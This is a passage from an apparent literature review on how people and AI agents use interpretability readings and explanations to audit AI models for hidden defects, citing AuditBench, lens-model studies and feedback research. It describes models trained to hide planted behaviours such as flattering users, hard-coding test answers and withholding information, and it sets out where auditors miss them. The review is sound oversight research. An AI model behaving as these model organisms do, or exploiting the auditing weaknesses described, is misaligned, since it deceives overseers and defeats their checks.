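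People accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 36 per cent when they didn't. But the published percentages imply that the answers were right about 55 per cent of the time in the helpful cases and 44 per cent in the others. In lens-model terms, these helpfulness ratings had a cue validity of about 0.11 and a cue utilization of about 0.53. Part of that utilization may reflect the verdicts' influence on the ratings, because people rated the explanation after giving their verdict.

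A smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), reports a larger benefit. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions that involved evaluating trust, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. This average gain could come entirely from cases where the explanation was right, so it doesn't show that people would catch a wrong one.

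### Steps that aren't there

Some flaws in reasoning are much easier to notice than others. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) showed each of 800 online workers a picture and a short description of a situation, along with a model's moral judgement and the reasoning for it. Some workers saw sound reasoning, while others saw reasoning in which the researchers had removed a step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail.

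People reported an error in 69 per cent of cases where the reasoning contained a contradiction and 66 per cent where it contained an invented detail, but only 39 per cent where it was missing a step. Because 15.5 per cent of people reported an error in sound reasoning, even the figure for missing steps probably includes some false alarms. People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict and trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

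People's ratings of trust correlated at 0.82 with their agreement with the verdict. This suggests that they judged the model largely by its conclusion, though they answered the two questions one after the other, which may have made the answers more alike. They also reported errors more often when the wording was hedged (50.4 per cent of cases) than when it was confident (40.5 per cent), counting sound and flawed reasoning together.

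The difficulty of noticing missing steps is especially relevant to oversight because a model can base its answer on a hint and omit it from reasoning that otherwise reads well. The omissions in this experiment were probably easier to notice than an unmentioned hint, which may not leave a gap in the argument as they did. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in reasoning that six models produced without tampering.

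### Checking against sources

An overseer who can't check an argument may still be able to check the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers reviewed an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. Everyone saw the verdict (true or false), the system's level of certainty, and two boxes that opened the documents it had used. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

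Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, 10 to 28 per cent of participants followed links to outside sources. Having the documents on the same page probably made people more likely to open them. In pilot sessions, people concentrated so much on the documents that they often ignored the system's verdicts and explanations, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit to draw attention back to the AI.

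Written explanations made people less likely to open every document. Among those who saw no explanation, 83 per cent did so, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw an explanation of the system's verdict and 55 per cent of those who saw an explanation of its uncertainty. But the explanations had no measurable effect on how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

People used 73.4 per cent of correct verdicts and 35.7 per cent of incorrect ones, so they could often tell them apart. They also used 62.6 per cent of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5 per cent of low-certainty ones, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were no more likely to be correct. The documents probably explain much of people's success, but everyone had access to them, so the experiment can't measure how much they helped.

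People who trusted the system less were more likely to report using the documents, and those who trusted it more were more likely to report using its explanations. If auditors behave similarly, those who already trust a model may be the least likely to consult evidence other than its explanations.

### Harder to read than prose

People did best in these experiments when they could compare a model's text with something else, such as the numbers in a maths question or a source document. Auditors can rarely check internal evidence this way. If a tool reports that a model was suspicious of a test, an auditor can't check the report by redoing a calculation, and the transcript may contain no evidence either way. The auditor is in much the same position as the people who judged exam answers they couldn't work out themselves, and who may have relied on how helpful an explanation felt.

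Translating activations into English makes them easier to read but doesn't solve this problem. The translation may also sound confident and so discourage scrutiny, or auditors may read it instead of the transcript because it is more convenient. These are extrapolations, because nobody in these experiments was a professional auditor or had readings of a model's internals.

Lists of features avoid the persuasive prose of written reasoning, but the auditor still has to work out which features mattered. People struggled to identify which of four English sentences had influenced the next one, so they are unlikely to do better with hundreds of feature labels. Levy and colleagues identified the influential sentence by deleting a sentence and running the model again. Researchers can similarly switch off a feature and show the auditor how the model's output changes.

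## What do AI auditors do with interpretability tools?

Most experiments on auditing with interpretability tools use AI agents as the auditors. Human audits are scarce. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one exercise in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, and another in which outputs alone were not enough to identify deliberately underperforming models. People cannot repeat an audit once they know what was wrong with the model, but an AI agent starts each audit with no memory of the last, so researchers can run it hundreds of times and change only its tools.

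### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

The models in AuditBench are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using one of two methods. The milder method trained models to imitate evasive replies, and the stricter one also penalised confessions. There is one model for each combination of behaviour, source of training material and method, which makes 56 in total.

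The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under audit in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. Once it had written 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 audits.

Three of the black-box tools came in plain and assisted versions. Prefilling forces the opening words of the model's reply, user sampling has the model write the user's message, and text completion has it continue raw text. In the assisted versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them and gives the agent the results. Another black-box tool let the agent read conversations between the model and Petri, an automated auditor.

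| Tool added to chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were steering towards honesty, steering towards confession, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle. They helped mainly on the easiest targets, models that had learned from documents and had milder training against confession. On these models, the agent succeeded in an average of 46.9 per cent of audits with a white-box tool, compared with 40.2 per cent with chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the milder training. On models with the stricter training, they lowered the success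 rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

The assisted black-box tools did better even on the easiest targets, but they also had advantages that don't come from using outputs. The agent could give the helper model a hint about what to try, and a single call returned up to 100 responses. Unlike a human auditor with an interactive tool, the agent couldn't use the autoencoder, the logit lens or the oracle to examine a conversation it found suspicious, because these tools always returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts.

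### Good evidence and failed audits

Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces informative output but the agent does no better with it. In one test, they assessed the output alone by asking a judge model that knew the hidden behaviour whether the output pointed to it. Knowing the answer makes evidence easier to recognise, so this test probably overstates how useful the tools would be to an auditor.

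Sometimes the agent did use internal evidence well. One group of models is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 audits with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the sparse autoencoder. After seeing feature labels about AI governance and criticism of government, the agent asked about AI policy until the model's answers confirmed the bias.

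The agent did better on the same model with other tools, succeeding in 14 audits with the activation oracle and in 15 with assisted prefilling or assisted text completion. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools, including the filter that selected which features the agent saw. The autoencoder might do worse on a model not used for tuning.

Sheshadri and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap, one of which is that agents under-use good tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents that could prefill the model's response often chose opening words the model would probably have used anyway. In a blog post on the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues add that agents often called a useful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation.

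The paper's examples of under-use all involve black-box tools, which also produce outputs. So although the agents look like overseers who fall back on outputs, they were neglecting unfamiliar ways of questioning a model, and there is no sign that they avoided internal evidence in particular.

Noisy tools can also distract an agent from a search that would have succeeded. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. They identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone, but identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 of 64, down from 60.

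Steering towards honesty did more damage. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false confessions. The agent gave a white-box tool's output too much weight, which is the opposite of neglecting it.

The remaining explanation is that an agent may have the right evidence but fail to turn it into a hypothesis. Some of the audited models respond to impossible programming problems by writing code that returns hard-coded answers to the tests, and present it as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder picked out features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". That feature is closely related to the behaviour, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't test for hard-coded answers.

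The same thing happened with output evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents mistook this for sycophancy. The feature label for the programming models at least leaves a lot to work out, because it names only a topic and an auditor has to guess what a model might be doing wrong within it. The regulation labels also named only a topic, but in that case a few direct questions were enough to expose the bias.

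A later experiment, in *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), made under-use less likely by placing internal readings next to the model's answers from the start. An auditing agent examined 163 medical models with a planted bias about patients' gender, age or race, such as choosing low doses for Asian patients. All three white-box tools helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty lowered the agent's score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Without white-box tools, the agent did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79.

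Wang and colleagues also found that results can depend on how researchers plant a behaviour. They retrained 80 of the small models from the Pando study because the original training had damaged the models' general abilities. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered the most ability, so its poor results in the original study may partly reflect this damage. AuditBench has the opposite risk, because training a model to have a planted behaviour leaves traces in the activations that may make it unrealistically easy to audit.

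### Evidence from the wrong case

AuditBench measures whether an agent reaches the right answer, and none of its 13 configurations supplied readings from the wrong model, so it can't show whether an agent checks that internal evidence is relevant. Yoo tested this by having a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. The model wrote one report on each passage under each of ten conditions and had to cite evidence for its findings.

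In one condition, the auditor received surface evidence, which consisted of key sentences from the passage with notes. In another, it received internal evidence from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, that had processed the passage. The internal evidence included labelled sparse-autoencoder features, logit-lens readings, records of how steering changed the model, and short descriptions of the model's activations. A hybrid condition combined the two. In the shuffled control, the internal evidence came from a different passage, and the auditor wasn't told.

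Auditors cited an average of 3.87 items per report when given surface evidence and 10.13 when given internal evidence. This is partly because the internal packages contained about 20 items and the surface packages about three. But the number of items available can't explain why auditors still cited 9.65 items per report when the evidence was shuffled.

Human reviewers scored the reports from four conditions on a scale from 1 to 5. Grounding is how well a report ties its claims to the passage. Misuse is how much it overreads or overcites evidence or relies on irrelevant internal evidence, so a lower score is better.

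| Evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled internal | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Thirty-nine of the 60 shuffled reports scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The average misuse score was the maximum of 5, so all 60 met the misuse threshold, and the 39 were the ones that were also largely right about the policy. Because they cited evidence from the wrong case, their reasoning was unsound, but someone who checked only their conclusions would probably have accepted them. Only three of the 39 contained any warning about weak evidence.

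The auditor cited 93.2 per cent of the available autoencoder entries when they belonged to the passage and 95.9 per cent when they didn't. Swapping in the wrong entries lowered the reports' average correctness by almost a full point, so the internal evidence evidently affected what the auditor wrote as well as what it cited.

Yoo calls this shallow use. The auditor seems to have treated a broad label such as "transparency" as support for any claim on a related theme. One passage from the EU's AI Act exempts certain systems from the high-risk category, but not systems that profile people. With shuffled evidence about AI deployment, the report missed part of the rule on profiling. The internal evidence supported much narrower conclusions than the labels suggested. Yoo separately tested which of Gemma's activations affected its answers to simple questions about obligations and authority. Only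 a few layers passed the test, and rewording the prompt was enough to remove the effect.

The auditor cited 33.9 per cent of the logit-lens entries in the package but only about 3 per cent each of the steering records and the activation descriptions. Readability can't fully explain this difference, because the activation descriptions were in plain English. But they were based on the autoencoder evidence, so citing both may have added little.

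An auditor in this task had good reason to ignore the internal evidence, because the passage contained everything the report had to get right, while the readings described how a different model had processed it. An auditor looking for a hidden defect has no such passage and could gain much more from a valid reading. The hybrid reports scored slightly higher for usefulness than those with surface evidence alone, but they also drew on the largest evidence packages, so Yoo doesn't attribute the gain to combining the two kinds of evidence.

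### Lens models of AI judges

AI judges in general do not reliably cite what influences their verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that language models asked to compare texts often changed their verdicts in response to superficial cues, such as a text's supposed source, without acknowledging those cues. Two other 2026 studies estimated how much weight AI judges give to cues, as lens-model researchers do with people.

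Laubrock had models judge whether short German chat messages came from students or from an AI system. The messages contained plenty of valid cues. A simple word-frequency classifier separated them with an AUROC of about 0.89, and classifiers trained on the models' own activations typically scored about 0.83. But the answers of one model, Gemma 3 12B, scored only about 0.28, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

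To find out why, Laubrock fitted the lens model to 34 properties of the messages, such as word length and readability. For most models with the usual assistant training, G was between about −0.5 and −0.6. A negative G means that the judge weighted the properties largely in the wrong direction. These models took long words and hard-to-read text as signs of AI authorship, but these AI messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. The models seem to have applied a stereotype of formal AI writing to messages designed to sound like a group chat. OLMo 2 had a positive G of 0.37 after its first stage of assistant training.

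These models misused valid cues that they already represented, so better internal representations wouldn't necessarily improve an AI auditor's verdicts.

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared how ten models and the European Court of Human Rights weigh the features of a case. They described 1,000 fair-trial cases by 45 features, such as delay or lack of access to a lawyer, and fitted weights to the court's decisions and to each model's. They scored each model's agreement with the court from −1 (opposite weights) to 1 (weights in the same proportions), with 0 meaning the weights were unrelated. Scores ranged from −0.21 to 0.84, and neither a model's price nor its general ability predicted its score.

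Claude Haiku 4.5, the investigator model in AuditBench, scored −0.06. When Weller and Barkett told it how strongly the court weighted each feature, its score rose by 0.68. In a second task, on credit decisions, the models' stated weights differed from their fitted ones. Haiku rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8 per cent of cases, although the fitted weights suggest the models made little use of it.

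Neither study included internal readings among the cues. The studies show that researchers can measure how much weight an AI judge gives each cue, and that those weights can be badly wrong. But we have no fitted estimate of how an AI auditor weighs a feature label against a transcript.

### From agents to people

People and AI models can judge the same material very differently. In a separate experiment that Laubrock cites, people distinguished AI chat messages from human ones with an AUROC of 0.82, while several small models tended to rate the AI messages as more human than the human ones. Larger models were closer to people. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, though it still labeled nearly all of the AI messages as human.

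The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of agent. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol both identified the more reliable of two sources every time. But when the researchers swapped the sources' track records, GPT-5.4's choices shifted by only 6.3 percentage points, while GPT-6 Sol's shifted by 100. Using these agents as stand-ins for human auditors would lead to opposite conclusions about whether people use such evidence. The main audits in AuditBench and Yoo's study each relied on a single small or mid-sized model. Stronger agents may make fuller use of their tools, but they won't necessarily reach better verdicts. The stronger agents that Karvonen and colleagues tested changed their answers in response to tool output but did no better overall.

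Prompting can quickly change how an agent weighs evidence. *What Counts as Evidence?* reports that adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence made two mid-sized models much more sensitive to a source's track record, by 39 and 47 percentage points. A smaller model's sensitivity barely changed. So an agent may neglect a cue because its prompt lacks an instruction, which makes its behaviour a doubtful guide to that of people, who have their own habits and training. The AuditBench agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour. Human overseers usually don't know whether there is anything to find, and in the dog-breed experiments people rejected a defective model only when they had both a warning and a suitable explanation.

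Agents don't get tired, and they receive a tool's whole output at once. A person who has to read hundreds of feature labels may stop after the first page, so people could under-use this output more than agents do. But language models use long inputs unreliably and are easily distracted by irrelevant text. In Yoo's study, larger evidence packages were associated with more misuse but were no more useful, though the type of evidence varied along with the amount.

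Expertise might help auditors avoid mistakes, but it doesn't do so reliably. An interpretability researcher knows that a feature label is only a hypothesis and might have noticed that a reading belonged to another case. Yoo's auditor cited the wrong evidence even though every item came with caveats. But data scientists who saw a planted fault in a chart often explained it away, and experts in lens-model studies have weighted cues more consistently than novices, but with no better weights.

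The agents in the agent studies faced no accountability for their conclusions. The AuditBench agent could make ten guesses with no penalty if nine were wrong, so it lost nothing by including a hunch based on a feature label. A human auditor whose report could delay a release may have to defend a single conclusion to people who have never seen a feature label. The agent studies can't show how that pressure would affect the auditor's use of internal readings.

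Findings about the tools are safer to apply to human auditors than findings about the AI agents that use them. A steered model that confesses to faults it doesn't have will do the same for a human auditor, and a label that names only a topic will be just as vague. Tests on AI agents, even more capable ones, don't show how a person would respond to either.

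## Can training or feedback change which evidence people use?

People's habits of weighing evidence are harder to change than an AI agent's, which researchers can change by adding a sentence to its prompt. Psychologists have compared several kinds of feedback that might change people's habits. In a typical experiment, people judge a long series of cases from the same few cues and receive feedback after each case or block of cases. Researchers then compare lens-model statistics from the first and last blocks.

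### Outcomes, habits and true weights

Lens-model researchers distinguish three main kinds of feedback:

- With outcome feedback, judges learn the truth about each case after judging it. An auditor might learn that a model they passed had a hidden defect.
- With cognitive feedback, judges learn about their own habits, usually as fitted weights. An auditor might learn that their ratings gave outputs a weight of 0.8 and the internal reading a weight of 0.1.
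- With task information, judges learn how the cues really relate to the truth. An auditor might learn that the reading deserves twice as much weight as the outputs.

The auditor in the earlier worked example used weights of 0.8 and 0.1 both when the reading was the better cue and when it was worthless. Cognitive feedback would be identical in the two situations, so the auditor couldn't tell from it whether to change the weights. Outcome feedback would differ, but the auditor would have to work out the right weights from a series of hits and misses, whereas task information gives them directly.

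It is hard to tell from outcomes which way of judging is better, because even good judgments are sometimes wrong. If one method is right 75 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, the worse method will do at least as well as the better one over 20 cases about a fifth of the time. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) reviews research indicating that people may also drop a good method after a mistake. It cites a 1973 experiment in which people who received outcome feedback did worse than people who received none.

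Karelaia and Hogarth analysed how much people improved in lens-model studies with repeated trials. Over about 100 trials, average achievement rose from 0.41 in the first block to 0.59 in the last. They also calculated G × Rs, the product of matching and consistency. Unlike achievement, this product doesn't depend directly on how predictable the environment is.

| Feedback | G × Rs at the start | Gain in G × Rs | Achievement at the start | Gain in achievement |
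|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcome | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Cognitive | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task information | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The rows overlap because some studies gave more than one kind of feedback. They also can't be compared directly, because people who received task information started lowest and had the most room to improve. After controlling for starting level and features of the task, Karelaia and Hogarth estimated that task information added between 0.08 and 0.12 to the gain in G × Rs but had no detectable effect on the gain in achievement. Outcome and cognitive feedback had no detectable effect on either gain.

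Task information is therefore the best supported of the three, but its benefit is modest, and the evidence for it comes from comparing different studies. Only 19 environments with task information had figures for the gain in G × Rs, and only ten had no feedback at all.

Some other patterns are encouraging for auditing, where transcripts and internal readings often overlap. In environments with highly redundant cues, G × Rs averaged 0.46 where people had no opportunity to learn and 0.83 where they did. Where cues did not overlap, the averages were 0.72 and 0.73, respectively. But the comparison for highly redundant cues rests on 25 environments, which may have differed in other ways. Some evidence also suggested that people who started with more expertise improved less.

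### Learning from an automated judge

Some interpretability tools produce something close to a verdict, such as a probe's score for deception. An auditor who uses one has a second judgment to consider, based on its own weighting of the evidence and subject to its own errors. Engineers who design alerts for air traffic control face a similar problem. Bass and Pritchett (2008), in *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, apply the lens model to the person and the automation separately, then measure how each one's judgments relate to the other's and to the truth.

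Their method has three phases. People first judge cases alone, then judge with the automation's verdict available, and finally predict what the automation will conclude. Three of the measures describe how the person responds to the automation:

- Conflict is the disagreement between the person's initial judgment and the automation's.
- Compromise is how far the person moves towards the automation's judgment after seeing it.
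- Adaptation is how the person's own way of judging changes with experience of the automation.

An auditor compromises by rating a model's risk at 30, seeing a tool's rating of 70 and settling on 50. An auditor adapts if their initial ratings move closer to the tool's over many cases. Researchers who recorded only final verdicts could not distinguish either response from agreement that existed before the auditor saw any of the tool's ratings.

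Bass and Pritchett tested the method on a simplified task in which people predicted conflicts between aircraft. Some participants' displays included information about the automation's judgment strategy, which affected how much they disagreed with the automation and how far they compromised with it. Participants also learned from the automation over time, and those who judged better on their own were better at predicting its judgments.

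Compromise is only useful when the automation is more likely to be right than the person, so a change in compromise isn't necessarily an improvement. An earlier test of the method, *Human-Automated Judgment Learning* (Bass and Pritchett, 2002), found that participants tended to overestimate how closely their judgments matched the automation's. An auditor who made the same mistake might see no need to look closely at a tool's output.

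The prediction phase could be especially informative in auditing. If auditors can predict a tool's reading from the transcript alone, the reading probably adds little. If they can't, either the reading contains new information or they don't understand the tool, and researchers would need to know the truth about each case to tell which.

Information about an automated aid can also improve people's judgments. In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust with decision aids*, Seong and Bisantz (2008) had people identify aircraft with an aid that varied in quality. Some participants received information about the aid, derived from the lens model. These participants identified aircraft significantly better than the others and could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust matched the aid's quality more closely.

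Trust that tracks a tool's quality is more useful than greater trust, because it lets people discount a bad tool as well as use a good one. The researchers call this information cognitive feedback, although it described the aid's judgments rather than the participants' own. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012), a chapter on the same research, explains that designers can supply such information in advance to tell one judge about another's policy and performance. The information then serves much the same purpose as task information for someone deciding how much weight to give an aid.

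### An equation that people seldom opened

People may not consult a tool even when they know it is fairly accurate. Sieck and Arkes asked people to imagine they were new lawyers who had to predict whether potential jurors would support assisted suicide for the terminally ill. The jurors were real respondents to a 1993 survey. Participants saw each juror's age, political affiliation, drinking, religious attendance and opinion of premarital sex, and could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction.

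Participants knew that the equation had been right in 77 per cent of the cases used to build it, and that it might do slightly worse on new ones. It was right in 74 per cent of the cases held back for testing. The first experiment had 114 students. Among those who could open the equation, students who had received no feedback opened it in 43 per cent of cases, and students who had learned the right answers during a practice block opened it in 30 per cent, though the difference could be due to chance.

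People with access to the equation were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 61 to 62 per cent for those without it. They would have done better by always following the equation, or even by using only the juror's opinion of premarital sex, which correctly predicted 70 per cent of the held-back cases.

Overconfidence helps explain why people didn't use the equation. When participants thought they had disagreed with it, they estimated that they had been right about half the time or more, but they were right in only about a quarter of these cases. Dislike of statistics may also have contributed, because people with a more favourable attitude to statistics opened the equation more often (correlation 0.54).

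The second experiment, with 148 paid participants, tested two remedies. One group saw graphs that compared their confidence with their accuracy, but became no less overconfident. Another group had to stop periodically and consider whether they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. This group later opened the equation more often (in 39 to 48 per cent of cases, compared with 26 to 29 per cent), but was just as overconfident as the others. Sieck and Arkes suggest that monitoring their disagreements may simply have made people familiar with the equation.

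In the third experiment, 75 students judged a block of cases alone. Half of them then saw a graph of their results and answered questions about it from memory, including how often they had been right and how much they should adjust their confidence. Students could use the equation only afterwards.

| | Without this feedback | With this feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where people opened the equation | 48% | 68% |
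| Choices that matched the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Correct choices | 64% | 68% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 10 points | 6 points |

In a separate check without the equation, the same feedback lowered people's confidence but hardly changed their accuracy. This suggests that the feedback made people less sure of their own judgment, which led them to consult the equation.

This suggests that auditors may ignore a valid reading because they overrate their ability to judge from the outputs. Better information about the tool would not fully correct that. But the equation gave a complete verdict with a known accuracy, and most interpretability tools provide neither. Making auditors doubt their own judgment would do harm if it led them to follow a fluent but unreliable description of a model's activations.

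Professionals have ignored useful aids too. Sieck and Arkes describe a formula that helped doctors in an emergency room identify heart disease. When its use became optional, doctors there applied it to only 2.8 per cent of patients.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

Another approach is to change what people must do when they make a decision. Medical researchers call measures that interrupt a quick judgment, such as checklists and pauses, "cognitive forcing". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites medical studies in which such measures improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about common biases did.

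In a test of this idea, 199 online workers saw photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. In a quarter of cases, the system failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, so it suggested replacements for the wrong one.

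In the ordinary designs, the suggestions and explanations appeared immediately, sometimes with a note of the AI's confidence. In the three forcing designs, workers had to request the AI's help, make their own choice first or wait 30 seconds, depending on the design. The figures below are for picking the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
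| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people notice the AI's mistakes but hardly changed their overall accuracy. The AI was right in three-quarters of cases, so the averages imply that forcing reduced people's accuracy in those cases from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. Forcing could still be worthwhile for an auditor if missing a defect is much worse than raising a false alarm.

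On the complete task, which included choosing a replacement, people followed the AI's mistaken suggestions in 30 per cent of cases with ordinary designs and 26 per cent with forcing designs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even with forcing designs, people caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes than those who worked without the AI.

The results don't show that people made better use of the explanations. Someone who has to choose first, or wait half a minute, may just look harder at the photograph. Similarly, auditors might read the transcript more closely without making more use of internal evidence.

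People found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do better with designs they liked less and trusted less. User ratings would therefore be a poor basis for choosing auditing software, as they were for choosing explanations in Palod and colleagues' study.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who scored high and low on enjoyment of effortful thought, the trait that seemed to affect how people used explanations in Cau and Spano's loan and job study. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefited the high scorers. On the complete task, only the high scorers improved significantly when the AI was wrong. But both groups became much better at picking the right ingredient to remove, with high scorers rising from 8 to 29 per cent and low scorers from 9 to 26 per cent.

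With ordinary designs, people who scored high on enjoyment of hard thinking copied the AI's wrong ingredient more often than low scorers, at 77 against 50 per cent. Low scorers were hardly ever right in these cases either, but they made more mistakes of their own. Recruiting auditors who enjoy thinking hard would not be enough to stop them deferring to a model.

### Novices and experts

Experience with interpretability tools could change which evidence people use, even though short interventions do not. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a model that predicted which Titanic passengers survived. The researchers grouped participants using a test of AI knowledge and an interview about their experience. All participants received a SHAP tutorial and SHAP charts, and could write their own code.

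Novices tended to build their understanding around the charts, which they studied closely and treated as accurate. Experts usually began with questions about the data, looked at one example of each kind of chart and skimmed the rest. Many preferred to check a pattern with their own code. One expert said plotting the age distribution would be simpler than using SHAP values.

Naqvi and colleagues describe novices as over-using SHAP and experts as under-using it. Some of the experts' caution was reasonable, because they wanted to know how the tool calculated its values before relying on them. But several blamed SHAP for faults that came from the data or the model. Only two experts recognized that the tool had not caused these faults and that the charts had helped to reveal them. An auditor who makes the same mistake might dismiss a strange internal reading as a fault in the tool when it comes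 from a defect in the model.

On ten multiple-choice questions about the data and model, novices averaged 80.9 per cent and experts 74.2 per cent. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance. The questions also tested how well people could interpret model outputs and explanations, so people who had studied the charts had an advantage, and those who trusted the charts too much lost few marks for it. Experts were about as confident in their answers as novices.

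The study compared two groups at a single point in time, so it can't show how one person's habits change with experience. The experts were also young, as no participant was over 30. But its findings match those of an older experiment that Sieck and Arkes describe, in which people picked the winners of a baseball award. Participants knew a simple rule that would be right about 75 per cent of the time. Those who knew more about baseball used the rule less, did worse and were more confident.

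These studies suggest that novices may need practice in recognising when an explanation is wrong, while experts may need evidence that a tool can find something their usual methods miss. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained overseers to use explanations or internal readings and then measured the effect on their verdicts. The warning in the dog-breed experiments only gave people a hint about what to look for and did not teach them how much weight to give an explanation.

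### The shortage of training cases

Outcome feedback, calibration feedback and task information all depend on cases where somebody knows the truth. A weather forecaster gets a new case every day. An auditor who approves a model may never learn whether it had a hidden defect, since a defective model could still go a year without causing trouble.

Researchers can create cases by planting defects, as they did for AuditBench, but giving people much practice this way would be difficult. The learning studies in Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis averaged about 100 trials. If each audit took a working day, 100 audits would take about five months. AuditBench has only 14 behaviours, so an auditor would soon start to recognise them.

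Auditors would need much less practice with task information, which tells them how well each kind of evidence predicts defects. Researchers could run an interpretability tool on many models with known defects, measure how much its readings improve predictions of those defects over outputs alone, and give auditors the result. But the result would apply only to defects like the ones in those models.

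Even in experiments with simpler tasks, training conditions have often differed from ordinary ones. Karelaia and Hogarth found that only 8 per cent of laboratory learning studies had highly redundant cues, and note that it is often unclear which situations lens-model results apply to.

Training auditors on models with planted defects may be especially misleading. White-box tools helped with some AuditBench models, but activation-reading tools added nothing in CHIVE, where the behaviours arose in ordinary training. Auditors would learn to give internal readings some weight if they trained on the AuditBench models where white-box tools helped most, but would learn to ignore those readings if they trained on CHIVE.

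Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the true weights for planted defects are 0.3 for the outputs and 0.6 for the internal reading. If training teaches an auditor who starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.1 to use the right proportions, and the auditor stays just as consistent, achievement on planted defects rises from 0.30 to 0.54. But if the reading is worthless for real defects, the same training lowers achievement on them from 0.24 to 0.11. A company that tested its auditors only on models with planted defects would miss this decline.

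## How much weight do professional assessments give to such evidence?

Without training in how to weigh readings of a model's internals, people who assess AI systems have to rely on their own judgment and habits. Financial auditors are a useful comparison because they also weigh a tool's findings against a plausible account from whoever is being audited. Researchers have tested how auditors respond when the tool is an AI system.

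### Financial auditors

Company accounts often depend on uncertain estimates, such as how much a bank will lose on its loans. An audit firm may ask its own specialist for an independent estimate. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a client's figures when the contradictory evidence came from their firm's AI system rather than a human specialist.

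An earlier version of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which 170 auditors from the four largest accounting firms reviewed a fictional bank. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The researchers told some participants that this evidence came from the firm's valuation group and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The evidence was otherwise identical, and both groups thought their firm regarded its source as credible.

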